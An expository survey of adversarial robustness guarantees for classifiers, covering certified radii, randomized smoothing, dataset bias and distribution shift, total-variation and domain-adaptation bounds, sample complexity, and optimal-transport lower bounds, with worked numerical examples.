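# Adversarial robustness guarantees when the training data are biased or their true distribution is unknown

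## What a robustness guarantee promises, and about which data

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning classifier to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately tampers with its input. A classifier assigns each input (a photograph, a sound recording, a row of medical readings) to one of a fixed list of classes, and it learns to do so from labelled examples. Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no attack of a stated size can succeed. The public usually sees such guarantees as a percentage, nearly always of the examples in a benchmark dataset. Whether that percentage also holds in the hospital or on the road where the classifier will work depends on how the dataset was put together.

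### Attacks and robust error

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier misclassify it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that such alterations take little computation to produce but rarely occur by chance. Testing with random noise therefore reveals little about them.

Any guarantee must specify what the attacker may do, usually by setting a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to an input under some measure of distance. The ℓ∞ distance limits the change to each pixel separately. On images whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, the common budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 8. The ℓ2 distance limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. An ℓ2 budget of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter,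 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). The theory assumes an optimal adversary, which finds a successful attack within the budget whenever one exists.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define the two error rates that matter here. For a classifier f and a distribution D of inputs x with labels y, they are, in slightly simplified notation:

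Standard error = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ], for (x, y) ~ D

Robust error = Pr[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ], for (x, y) ~ D

Since x′ may equal x, the robust error is never smaller than the standard error. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) classify 82–94% of the unaltered test images correctly, but only 27–64% under attack at a budget of 8/255. The best of the ten models that *Auto-ART* (2026) takes from a public leaderboard reaches 70.69% under attack on the same benchmark. The accuracies under attack were measured against particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them.

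Adversarial training tries to bring the robust error down directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], for (x, y) ~ D

Here θ is the network's parameters, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training, which adjusts θ until the loss is low on even the worst allowed version of each example. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the inner maximum. It starts from a random point within the budget, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves the image back within the budget if it has left, and repeats. The network then trains on the altered image as if it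 were an ordinary one.

Mądry and colleagues tested how close this search comes to the optimal adversary by restarting it from 100,000 random points around single images, and it kept arriving at nearly the same loss. This is decent evidence that similar methods will not do much better, but not proof, and they concede that isolated worse points may exist. Brau and colleagues point out that because the search may miss the worst case, adversarial training minimises only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and one can measure the resulting model's robustness only by attacking it. The expectation in the formula is also taken over D, so training does not account for how often an input will occur anywhere else.

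### Certificates at a point, and certified accuracy

A pointwise certificate replaces the search with a proof. For one given input, it is a radius within which no perturbation can change the prediction. One way to obtain it starts from the scores that a network computes for each class before it names the class with the highest. Suppose the designer has built the network so that its scores cannot change faster than L times the change in the input (a Lipschitz bound). For ℓ2 perturbations, the formula in Brau and colleagues then becomes:

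certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

With scores of 3.0 and 1.6 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.99. Cohen and colleagues instead use randomized smoothing, which works with any network. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy with the network, and returns the most common class. If that class has a share of at least p_A and every other class has at most p_B, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. At σ = 0.5, shares of 97.7% and 2.3% give a radius of 1.0. Because the shares are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, this certificate holds with a chosen high confidence, not with certainty.

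Neither calculation uses any image other than x, so once training has ended, a certificate at x holds whatever the data distribution is. Neither calculation uses the true label either. Brau and colleagues note that if the network is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong throughout the certified region around x.

Even if a network classifies x correctly, giving the same answer for a altered version of x can be wrong. The usual definition of robustness assumes that changes within the budget leave the true label alone. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. They took a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and altered digits within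 that budget to make people see them as other digits. The model agreed with human labelers on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and on 12% of those the researchers altered by hand. The model's certificates were sound, but a budget of 0.4 is large enough to turn some digits into others.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and has a certificate for at budget ε. Cohen and colleagues reported 49% on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and 12% at a radius of 3.0. Progress since then has come partly from scale. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz-bounded networks with one to two billion parameters and improved on earlier networks of that type by up to 8% at a radius of 1. Certified accuracy tends to underestimate robust accuracy (one minus the robust error), because a method may fail to certify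 an input that is in fact safe. Accuracy under attack tends to overestimate robust accuracy. Both are averages over a test set, so they are claims about the distribution the test set came from.

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly and with a certificate. Each certificate applies to one image and remains true wherever and whenever the classifier is used. The 80% rate is an estimate of how the classifier would perform on other images from the same source, and it would typically shift by a point or two on another 1,000 of them.

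The 80% by itself implies nothing about images from elsewhere. For example, 900 of the 1,000 images might show daytime scenes, of which 780 are certified and correct, and the other 100 might show night scenes, of which only 20 are. If half of the images in actual use show night scenes, certified accuracy drops to about 53%, and if all of them do, it drops to 20%, even though the attacks are no stronger and the proofs still hold. One could compute certificates for the new images without labels and count the stable predictions, but finding out how many of those are correct would require labels.

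### The dataset and the world

The dataset distribution, D, is the one the training and test data came from. The true distribution, T, is the distribution of inputs and labels where the classifier will be used. Dataset bias here means any difference between D and T. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, draw the same distinction when they consider how a biased dataset affects their own guarantees. Research on robustness often treats dataset bias separately from attacks. For example, Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, covers perturbations and distribution shifts in separate parts of the thesis. A user who needs a guarantee has to consider bias and attacks together, because the robust error on T depends on both.

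D and T may differ in their class proportions. A skin clinic photographs moles that a doctor already found suspicious, so a third of its images might show melanoma, compared with one in 300 in a screening programme. If an adversary succeeds on 30% of the melanoma images and 5% of the harmless ones, the robust error is about 13% at the clinic and 5% in the screening programme. The overall error is lower in the screening programme even though melanoma images are just as vulnerable there, which is a good reason to ask for the robust error of each class.

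If the new proportions are known and nothing else has changed, one can reweight the old results. But a system that must also keep its answers reliable may then have to answer fewer requests. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies this without an adversary, using classifiers that can decline to answer user requests, some of which fall outside every class the system knows. When the share of requests outside the known classes rose to 30%, the precision of the old policy fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting brought it back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

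How often each kind of input appears may also differ, as in the day and night example. A pedestrian should be labelled as one at any hour, so the rule that links images to labels stays the same and only the frequency of the images changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift, written T(x, y) = T(x) · D(y | x). Benchmarks are prone to it because, as Tramèr and colleagues note, their makers often clean and normalise the data, which leaves some inputs that people would label without hesitation with no chance of appearing.

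A subtler difference is a misleading correlation: some feature, meaning a property or part of the input, goes with the label in D but goes with it less, or not at all, in T. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of PASCAL VOC, a photograph collection in which water is a strong predictor of the class "boat". They measure the bias of a feature z as the gap between two probabilities:

d(z) = | Pr_D[ class | z ] − Pr_T[ class | z ] |

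Suppose boats appear in half of all images under both distributions, and water appears in 90 of every 100 boat images. If water also appears in 2 of every 100 other images in D and 30 of every 100 in T, then an image with water contains a boat with probability 0.98 in D and 0.75 in T, and the bias is 0.23. Each photograph has the same label under both distributions, and a person who looks at the whole picture would label it the same way under both. Only a classifier that relies on the water makes more mistakes in T than in D.

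Finally, the labelling rule may change. For example, a clinic may lower the blood-pressure reading at which it records hypertension, so that some readings now get a different label. Every certificate still holds because the predictions are as stable as before, but some predictions are now wrong. This change is also the hardest of these differences to notice. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore assumes that the rule stays fixed, since the size of a change cannot be measured without labels from the new setting. In *Available Guardrails*, reweighting the data by the frequency of each kind of input did not help with such a change. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 0.913, but only by roughly halving the share of requests that the system answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

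An unknown T and a biased D are different problems with different remedies. A distribution is unknown whenever one has only a sample from it, even if the sample comes from the right source. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that fitted its training images fully even under attack, yet reached only 47% accuracy under attack on test images from the same source. More images from that source help close this gap. A biased dataset comes from the wrong source, and more daytime photographs, for example, add no information about night scenes. The error bar on a test result accounts for the limited sample but not for the bias. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a bound that is the sum of a term for each problem. Distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst distribution within a stated distance of D, is one response to bias.

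### Adversaries that choose what the classifier sees

All the attackers so far perturb the input, but Wäldchen and colleagues study one that instead chooses which features the classifier sees. Their classifier, Arthur, receives only part of each image, such as a limited number of pixels. A cooperative program called Merlin picks a part meant to lead Arthur to the right class, and an adversarial program called Morgana picks one meant to lead it to the wrong class. Arthur does not know which program sent the part and may answer "Don't know!". The completeness error is the share of inputs on which Merlin fails, and the soundness error is the share on which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class. The researchers see a similarity to ordinary adversarial robustness, in that hiding parts of an object should not make it pass for something else, just as a tiny change to an image should not alter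 the decision.

These two error rates are also averages over a distribution, so bias distorts them in the same way. Suppose Arthur accepts water as proof of a boat, and Morgana can mislead him only by showing him water in an image without a boat. With the proportions supposed above, she succeeds on 2% of the images without boats in D and on 30% of those in T.

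## Separating sampling error from dataset bias

A single inequality limits the error on T, with one term for the limited test sample and another for the bias of the dataset.

### The basic inequality

Let E be the set of labelled inputs on which a finished classifier fails. If failing means that an optimal adversary succeeds, the probability of E is the robust error. This probability is D(E) under distribution D and T(E) under distribution T. Suppose that a share p of N fresh test examples from D fall in E.

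Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of N independent yes-or-no results lies far below its expected value:

Pr[ D(E) − p > t ] ≤ exp(−2Nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to a small probability η and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − η, D(E) is at most p + √(log(1/η) / (2N)), where log is the natural logarithm.

The second step goes from D to T. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set:

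TV(D, T) = max over sets J of | T(J) − D(J) |

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no examples in common. Since E is one of the sets J, T(E) can exceed D(E) by at most this distance. Together, the two steps give

T(E) ≤ p + √( log(1/η) / (2N) ) + TV(D, T)

The first step fails if the developers chose the classifier because it did well on these test examples. The share p must also include every failure, even those that a particular attack would miss. It will if it includes every input that the classifier gets wrong or has no certificate for.

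In the earlier example of day and night scenes, 200 of 1,000 images were misclassified or uncertified, so p is 0.2. If the share of night scenes rises from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.4. At η = 0.05 the sampling term is 0.04, so the bound is 0.64, compared with an actual failure rate of about 0.47. If every image shows a night scene, the distance is 0.9 and the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative.

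### The bound for each class

Wäldchen and colleagues prove a version of this inequality (Lemma B.6) for Arthur, the classifier that sees only chosen features. It covers four rates: the completeness error and the soundness error in each of two classes. For all four limits to hold together with probability 1 − η, each may fail with probability η/4, so the sampling term becomes √(log(4/η) / (2N)). The distance between D and T is measured within each class, and the bias term is the larger of the two distances.

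The lemma contains a counting mistake. It divides the failures in one class by N, the size of the whole test set, although the error rate within a class is the number of failures divided by the number of examples in that class. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test images show boats, and that Merlin fails on all 100 and on none of the others. The lemma's formula gives a measured completeness error of 0.01, but the rate for boats is 1. Even when the classes are equally large, the formula halves each measured rate. For a class l with N_l test examples, the correct bound is

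error on T_l ≤ (failures in class l) / N_l + √( log(4/η) / (2N_l) ) + TV(D_l, T_l)

where D_l and T_l are the two distributions restricted to class l. Hoeffding's inequality applies because, given the class sizes, the examples in each class are independent draws from D_l. For the 100 boats, the sampling term at η = 0.05 is 0.15.

With 10,000 examples in the class, the sampling term is about 0.015. (If the whole test set has 10,000 examples, split evenly between two classes, it is 0.021.) If the measured error is 0.05 and the distance is 0.2, the bound is about 0.265. Increasing the number of examples in the class to a million reduces the sampling term to 0.0015 and the bound to about 0.25, but the distance stays at 0.2 however large the test set is.

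Separate bounds for each class also account for differences in class proportions. In the earlier skin example, the screening programme's lower share of melanoma images is enough to put its overall distance from the clinic at 0.33, but the distance within each class is zero if nothing else has changed. The user can weight the class bounds by the proportions in T.

### Why the distance is hard to use

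The user rarely knows the distance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that one cannot estimate it accurately from finite samples if the distributions can be arbitrary. For example, two sets of 10,000 photographs from the same source will almost certainly have no image in common, so comparing them image by image gives a distance of 1 when the true distance is 0. One can instead sort the images into groups, such as day and night, and compare how often each group occurs, but this hides any differences within a group.

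A lower limit on the distance is easier to get. If a program can tell images from D and T apart with 70% accuracy, on fresh images with equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 0.4. But the inequality needs an upper limit, and a program's low accuracy doesn't provide one, because another program might do better. Measuring the distance within a class also requires labels from T, because without them we can't tell which images belong to the class.

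The distance also does not account for how similar two images are. Suppose the camera used in T prints the date in the corner of every picture and the camera used in D does not. The two distributions then have no images in common and the distance is 1, even if the corner has no effect on the classifier's output. Bounds based on transport distance avoid this problem because transport distance measures how far inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

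We cannot simply replace the distance with something smaller, though, because the error sometimes rises by the full distance. In the earlier boat example, Morgana's success rate on images without boats rises by 0.28 between D and T. If nothing else differs, the distance for that class is also 0.28, because the images on which she succeeds are exactly the ones that have become more common. The date stamp produces a larger distance but does no harm.

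### The domain-adaptation bound

Domain adaptation is the problem of training a classifier on one distribution for use on another. For this problem, Ben-David and colleagues replace total variation with a narrower distance that depends on the class H of classifiers under consideration, for example all the classifiers that one network could become with different parameters. Their HΔH-divergence is twice the largest difference between D and T in how often two classifiers from H disagree. It can be estimated without labels. For every classifier h in H, with probability at least 1 − η,

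error_T(h) ≤ error_D(h) + ½ d̂ + 4√( (2v log(2m) + log(2/η)) / m ) + λ

| Term | What it measures | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| error_D(h) | The standard error of h on D | Labelled examples from D |
| ½ d̂ | Half the divergence, as estimated from two samples | m unlabelled inputs from each of D and T |
| 4√(…) | An allowance for error in that estimate | The same inputs |
| λ | The lowest total of error on D and error on T that any one classifier in H can reach | Labelled examples from both D and T |

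The proof compares h with h*, the classifier in H that achieves λ. The error of h on T is at most the error of h* on T plus the rate at which the two classifiers disagree on T. That disagreement rate exceeds the rate on D by at most half the divergence. The classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on D is at most the sum of their errors on D. The errors of h* on T and D add up to λ.

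In the third term, v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With v = 100, η = 0.05 and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, this term is about 1.8, which makes the bound useless. With a million inputs from each, it falls to 0.22. Large neural networks have VC dimensions much higher than 100. Estimating the divergence also requires finding the classifier that best distinguishes the two samples. This is computationally intractable for most classes, and using a worse classifier makes the divergence look smaller than it is.

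The theorem covers only the standard error. The total variation inequality holds for any set of failures, including those an adversary causes, but the HΔH-divergence depends only on disagreements on unaltered inputs. A version for robust error would need a different divergence.

Similar unlabelled inputs do not guarantee that λ is small. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which points from T and D alternate along a line. Points from T all have label 1, and points from D all have label 0. Each classifier is a threshold that assigns label 1 to everything on its left and label 0 to the rest. With 1,000 points from each distribution, half the divergence is 0.001. One threshold is perfect on D and another is perfect on T, but no single threshold does well on both, so λ is 0.999.

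Covariate shift holds in this example, since no input has different labels under D and T. The researchers prove that, without labels from T, no learning algorithm is guaranteed to succeed given only covariate shift and a small divergence, or only covariate shift and a small λ. They also note that almost any labels are consistent with covariate shift in practice, because the same input will hardly ever appear in both samples.

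Guarantees are easier to obtain if the classifier may decline to answer. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) describes a line of work called PQ learning, which uses labelled examples from D and unlabelled inputs from T. The goal is a low error on T while declining few inputs from D. The classifier may still decline many inputs from T, so the user may get few answers, though reliable ones.

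### How many examples robust learning needs

The sampling term in the basic inequality applies to testing, and robustness does not increase it because robust error is still a proportion. However, training a robust classifier can take many more examples than training an ordinary one. Schmidt and colleagues prove this for a simple model with two classes. Inputs in each class follow a spherical Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, centred at θ for one class and −θ for the other. The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, while the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of up to about d^(1/4).

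A single labelled example is enough to build a linear classifier with a standard error of at most 1%. Each coordinate contains only a weak signal, but the signals add up over the d coordinates while the noise largely cancels. However, the classifier's weights also contain that example's noise. An adversary can change every coordinate by ε in whichever direction hurts the classifier, and these changes add up too. Averaging more examples reduces the noise in the weights, and the robust error falls to 1% once there are on the order of ε²√d examples.

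No algorithm can succeed with many fewer examples. When the number of examples is below the order of ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error is close to one half, no better than guessing. In the proof, the adversary moves both classes towards the origin by the amount that can be learned about θ from the training examples. With few examples, this shift fits within the adversary's budget and leaves the learner unable to tell the classes apart. The theorems leave the constants unspecified, so they describe only how the required number of examples grows. Going from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to the 150,528 of a 224 × 224 colour image increases that number about sevenfold, while standard learning in this model still needs one example.

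The gap depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, so rounding each one undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough for robust learning too. On MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, adding a layer that thresholds the pixels also greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robust learning. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than accuracy under attack.

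Two papers from 2026 consider the worst case over all distributions instead. They work in the PAC framework (for "probably approximately correct"), which asks how many examples are enough whatever the distribution, given a class H of VC dimension v. The best earlier bound for robust learning could grow exponentially with v. Montasser and, independently, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reduced this to linear growth. If some classifier in H has a robust error of zero, N examples are enough for a robust error on the order of

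(v + log(1/η)) / N

This is the same rate as for learning without an adversary. Hanneke and Shaeiri also match the ordinary rate when no classifier in H is perfect.

Both new methods repeatedly choose the classifier in H with the lowest robust error on a random part of the training data, then take a majority vote of the chosen classifiers. Adversarial training tries to make this choice just once, on the whole training set, which can fail however many examples there are. Each chosen classifier may still misclassify some altered version of most inputs, but the classifiers fail on different alterations, so most of them are right on any one altered input.

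Hanneke and Shaeiri turn this into a counting argument. Each voter is right on every allowed perturbation of the examples it trained on. A voter that fails on r examples must have trained without any of them, and only one in 2^r of the possible subsets leaves out all r. They conclude that at most 60v of the N examples would cause errors in a vote trained without them. For v = 100 and a million examples, that is at most 0.6%.

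These theoretical results assume that every training run finds the best classifier for its data, which adversarial training only approximates. Montasser also proves that some classes of classifiers require at least 2^(v+1) − 1 runs, however many examples are available. For linear classifiers, about v runs are enough.

The new bounds are consistent with the Gaussian result. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so learning them takes on the order of d examples in the worst case, with or without an adversary. Learning is much easier under the Gaussian model, where standard learning needs one example and robust learning needs on the order of √d, a gap that disappears in the worst case.

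A weaker robustness goal can also reduce the number of training examples needed. Robey shows that, for some classes, protecting against all but a small fraction of perturbations takes no more examples than standard learning. That helps when perturbations arise by chance, but an optimal adversary would look for the perturbations that remain harmful.

Both 2026 papers assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. Schmidt and colleagues note that their lower bound also applies to some distribution shifts. Their adversary applies the same perturbation to every input in a class, which is equivalent to moving the centre of the class by up to ε in each coordinate. A learner with too few examples is therefore as vulnerable to this kind of bias as to attacks. With enough examples from D, it can learn a classifier that withstands both, because the shift moves no input by more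 than ε in any coordinate.

The total variation distance for such a shift can be very large. If the noise has a standard deviation of d^(1/4), moving the centre by 0.25 in each of the d coordinates gives a distance of 0.65 when d is 3,072 and 0.99 when d is 150,528. The basic inequality would then be almost useless, even for a classifier that handles the shift well.

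## Working out the best possible defence against an optimal adversary

Even with unlimited examples from D and a perfect training method, a classifier may fail under attack, because some inputs from different classes lie so close together that no rule can protect them all. The distribution and the perturbation budget together therefore determine the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve. This minimum may differ between D and T, and a classifier that reaches it on D may be a poor choice for T.

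### The optimal robust classifier

For a distribution P and a budget ε, the optimal robust classifier is the one that reaches the lowest robust error:

R*(P, ε) = min over f of the robust error of f on P at budget ε

The minimum is taken over every rule for assigning classes to inputs, including rules that no network could learn. When ε is zero, the best rule is the Bayes classifier, which chooses the most probable class for each input separately. With an adversary, the class assigned to one input affects every example within ε of it, so changing that class may protect some of these examples and expose others. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) point out in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that the best decisions therefore can't be found one input at a time. They derived optimal robust classifiers, some exact and some approximate, for two or three normally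 distributed classes in any proportions.

### A worked example with two classes

Suppose each input is a single number, such as a medical reading. Readings in each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 2 for the positive class and −2 for the negative class. The adversary may change a reading by up to 1. These distributions are the same in D and T, but 90% of the examples in D are positive, compared with 50% in T.

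Take a classifier that answers "positive" whenever the reading is above a threshold t. The adversary does the most damage by lowering every positive reading by 1 and raising every negative reading by 1. The classifier then faces positives with mean 1 and negatives with mean −1. If a share π of the examples is positive, then

robust error = π Φ(t − 1) + (1 − π) Φ(−t − 1)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Raising t slightly loses some positives and saves some negatives. At the best threshold the two effects cancel:

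π exp(−(t − 1)²/2) = (1 − π) exp(−(t + 1)²/2)

Taking logarithms gives t = −½ log(π / (1 − π)). The best threshold is −1.10 for D and 0 for T.

No classifier has lower robust error than the threshold just derived. The adversary can apply the same two shifts against any classifier, leaving normal distributions with means 1 and −1, and this threshold is the Bayes classifier for those distributions.

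With the threshold at −1.10, the adversary succeeds on 1.8% of positives and 54% of negatives. The robust error is 7.0% on D, where negatives are rare, and 27.9% on T. A threshold of 0 would have reduced the robust error on T to 15.9%.

Without an adversary, the best threshold for D is −0.55. The classifier then gets 0.5% of positives and 7.3% of negatives wrong, which comes to 1.2% on D and 3.9% on T, where the lowest possible error is 2.3%. For any ε below 2, the best threshold is −log(π / (1 − π)) / (4 − 2ε), and the errors follow in the same way:

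| ε | Best threshold for D | Its robust error on D | Its robust error on T | Lowest possible on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.55 | 1.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | −0.73 | 3.4% | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | −1.10 | 7.0% | 27.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | −2.20 | 9.9% | 47.9% | 30.9% |
| 2 | always "positive" | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The same bias raises the error on T above the lowest possible by 1.7 percentage points without an adversary, and by 12.0 points when ε is 1. The increase is larger with an adversary because the adversary shrinks the gap between the class means from 4 to 4 − 2ε. Each reading is then weaker evidence of its class, so the optimal classifier relies more on the class proportions, and its threshold moves further from the middle. Both classes also have more readings near the middle, so moving the threshold by a given amount changes more answers. At ε = 1 the threshold has moved past the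 shifted mean of the negative class, so more than half of the negatives are misclassified. In relative terms, the error on T is about 75% above the lowest possible in both cases.

The extra error shrinks again as ε approaches 2, because by then no classifier does much better on T than guessing. But the error measured on D never rises above 10%, because always answering "positive" is right for 90% of D. A user who saw only that figure might think the classifier was moderately robust.

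Designing a classifier for the adversary can even increase the robust error on T. The classifier that ignores attacks has a threshold of −0.55, and against the adversary with ε = 1 its robust error is 8.7% on D and 19.3% on T. The optimal robust classifier for D reduces the error on D to 7.0% but increases it on T to 27.9%. This happens because the class proportions pull the robust threshold further from 0, and other kinds of bias need not have the same effect.

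Imbalance also creates a conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy. A threshold of 0 is best with or without an adversary when the classes are equal, but with 90% positives, moving the threshold from −0.55 (best without an adversary) to −1.10 (best against one) raises the error on unaltered inputs from 1.2% to 1.9%. Dobriban and colleagues found more generally that such trade-offs grow when the classes are imbalanced. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) shows that under certain conditions a slight imbalance makes the optimal robust classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs, even though imbalance makes the Bayes classifier more accurate because guessing the common class becomes safer. In the example above with ε = 1.5, going from 50% to 60% positives lowers the Bayes error from 2.3% to 2.2% but raises the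 ordinary error of the optimal robust classifier from 2.3% to 2.7%.

### Correcting the class proportions

If the user knows the class proportions in T, they can easily remove this bias by multiplying the loss on each training example by its class's share of T divided by that class's share of D. Here the weights are 5 for negatives and 0.56 for positives. The weighted robust error on D then equals the robust error on T, and the best threshold moves to 0. Weighting does not reduce sampling error. With 1,000 examples from D, the developers still have only 100 negatives to learn from.

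If the proportions in T are unknown, a threshold of 0 is still a reasonable choice. The adversary succeeds on 15.9% of each class, so the robust error is 15.9% whatever the proportions are. However, the error on D rises from 7.0% to 15.9%.

Both remedies require D and T to be identical within each class. A misleading correlation breaks that condition, and class weights cannot correct for it because they give photographs of boats on water and boats on land the same weight.

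### The lowest error as a pairing problem

A general formula for the lowest robust error exists for any two classes that are equally common. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved it first, and Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof for a slightly narrower set of classifiers:

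R* = ½ (1 − C)

C is the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart when every positive example is paired with a negative one. Finding C is a problem in optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total penalty for moving examples. Here the penalty is 0 for a move of up to 2ε and 1 for a longer move. When ε is zero, C is the total variation distance between the two classes and the formula gives the Bayes error.

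One half of the proof pairs positive examples with negative ones. If the two examples in a pair are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint. The classifier must give both the same label there, so it misclassifies at least one. The total number of errors is therefore at least the number of such pairs.

The other half shows that some classifier makes no more errors than that. When the number of examples is finite, a classifier can withstand every attack on any group of them that contains no close pair, by giving all inputs within ε of an example that example's label. This works because the neighbourhoods of examples from different classes do not overlap. The fewest possible failures is therefore the smallest number of examples whose removal leaves no close pair. By the König–Egerváry theorem on matchings, this equals the largest number of close pairs that can be formed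 without using any example twice.

For instance, let ε be 1, and take positives at 2, 3 and 6 and negatives at −3, 0 and 1. The close pairs are 2 with 0, 2 with 1, and 3 with 1. At most two of these pairs can be chosen without sharing an example (2 with 0 and 3 with 1), so every classifier fails on at least two of the six examples. A threshold of 1.5 fails on exactly two, the positive at 2 and the negative at 1. Pairing the remaining examples, 6 with −3, gives three pairs, of which only this last one is more than 2ε apart, so in the formula C is 1/3 and R* is 1/3.

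For continuous distributions, Pydi and Jog use Strassen's theorem, which states that C equals the largest value, over all closed sets A, of the probability that a positive example lies in A minus the probability that a negative example lies within 2ε of A. They turn the best A into a classifier that answers "positive" everywhere within ε of A. An adversary then cannot move a positive example in A out of the "positive" region, and can move a negative example into it only from within 2ε of A. In the earlier example with equal classes and ε = 1, sliding the negative class up by 2 moves its mean to 0. It then overlaps the positive class by 31.7%, and half of that is the 15.9% already derived.

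The formula as stated requires balanced classes, but the matching argument for finite datasets also works for unbalanced ones. With 90 positives and 10 negatives, a matching has at most 10 pairs, so the lowest robust error is at most 10%, as in the last row of the table.

With many features, the budget also determines which of them are worth using. Bhagoji and colleagues worked this out for normal distributions under an ℓ∞ budget, where the adversary can fully cancel any coordinate whose class mean is smaller than ε. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 2 or −2 depending on the class, 100 others have means of 0.2 or −0.2, and all are independent with standard deviation 1. The Bayes classifier uses all 101 coordinates and has an error of 0.2%, but an adversary with ε = 0.25 raises it to 18.8%. The optimal robust classifier uses only the strong coordinate, and its error is 4.0% under attack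 and 2.3% without an attack. If that coordinate is strong because of a misleading correlation in D, the best defence for D relies entirely on that correlation.

Even with one coordinate and two equally likely classes, the best boundary can depend on the adversary's budget, ε. Suppose both classes have mean 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best classifier assigns readings far from 0 to the more widely spread class. Pydi and Jog's formula puts the boundary at ±1.36 without an adversary and at ±2.35 when ε is 0.5. Developers who guess ε wrongly will therefore choose the wrong classifier, however good their data are.

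Bias can change the lowest robust error by at most the total variation distance between D and T, because the robust error of each classifier changes by at most that much. If a classifier is optimal for D, its robust error on T is above the lowest possible by at most twice the distance. In the worked example the distance is 0.4, so the two bounds are 40 and 80 percentage points, while the actual values are 8.9 and 12.0. The bounds are loose here because they hold for every kind of bias.

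### Limits computed on image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the pairing method to real images. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, measured the distance between every image in one class and every image in the other, and used a standard algorithm to find the best pairing. The classes were the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞ budgets, the lowest possible error was almost always zero until ε reached 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1, where the adversary can turn any image uniform grey.

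Under ℓ2 budgets, they compared the limit with adversarially trained networks. The gap widened as the budget grew, and it widened most on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training failed completely beyond budgets of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 classes were the best separated of the three by the pairing measure. Pydi and Jog obtained similar limits for other classes. For cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error stayed at zero up to an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, five times the usual budget, and at an ℓ2 budget of 3.

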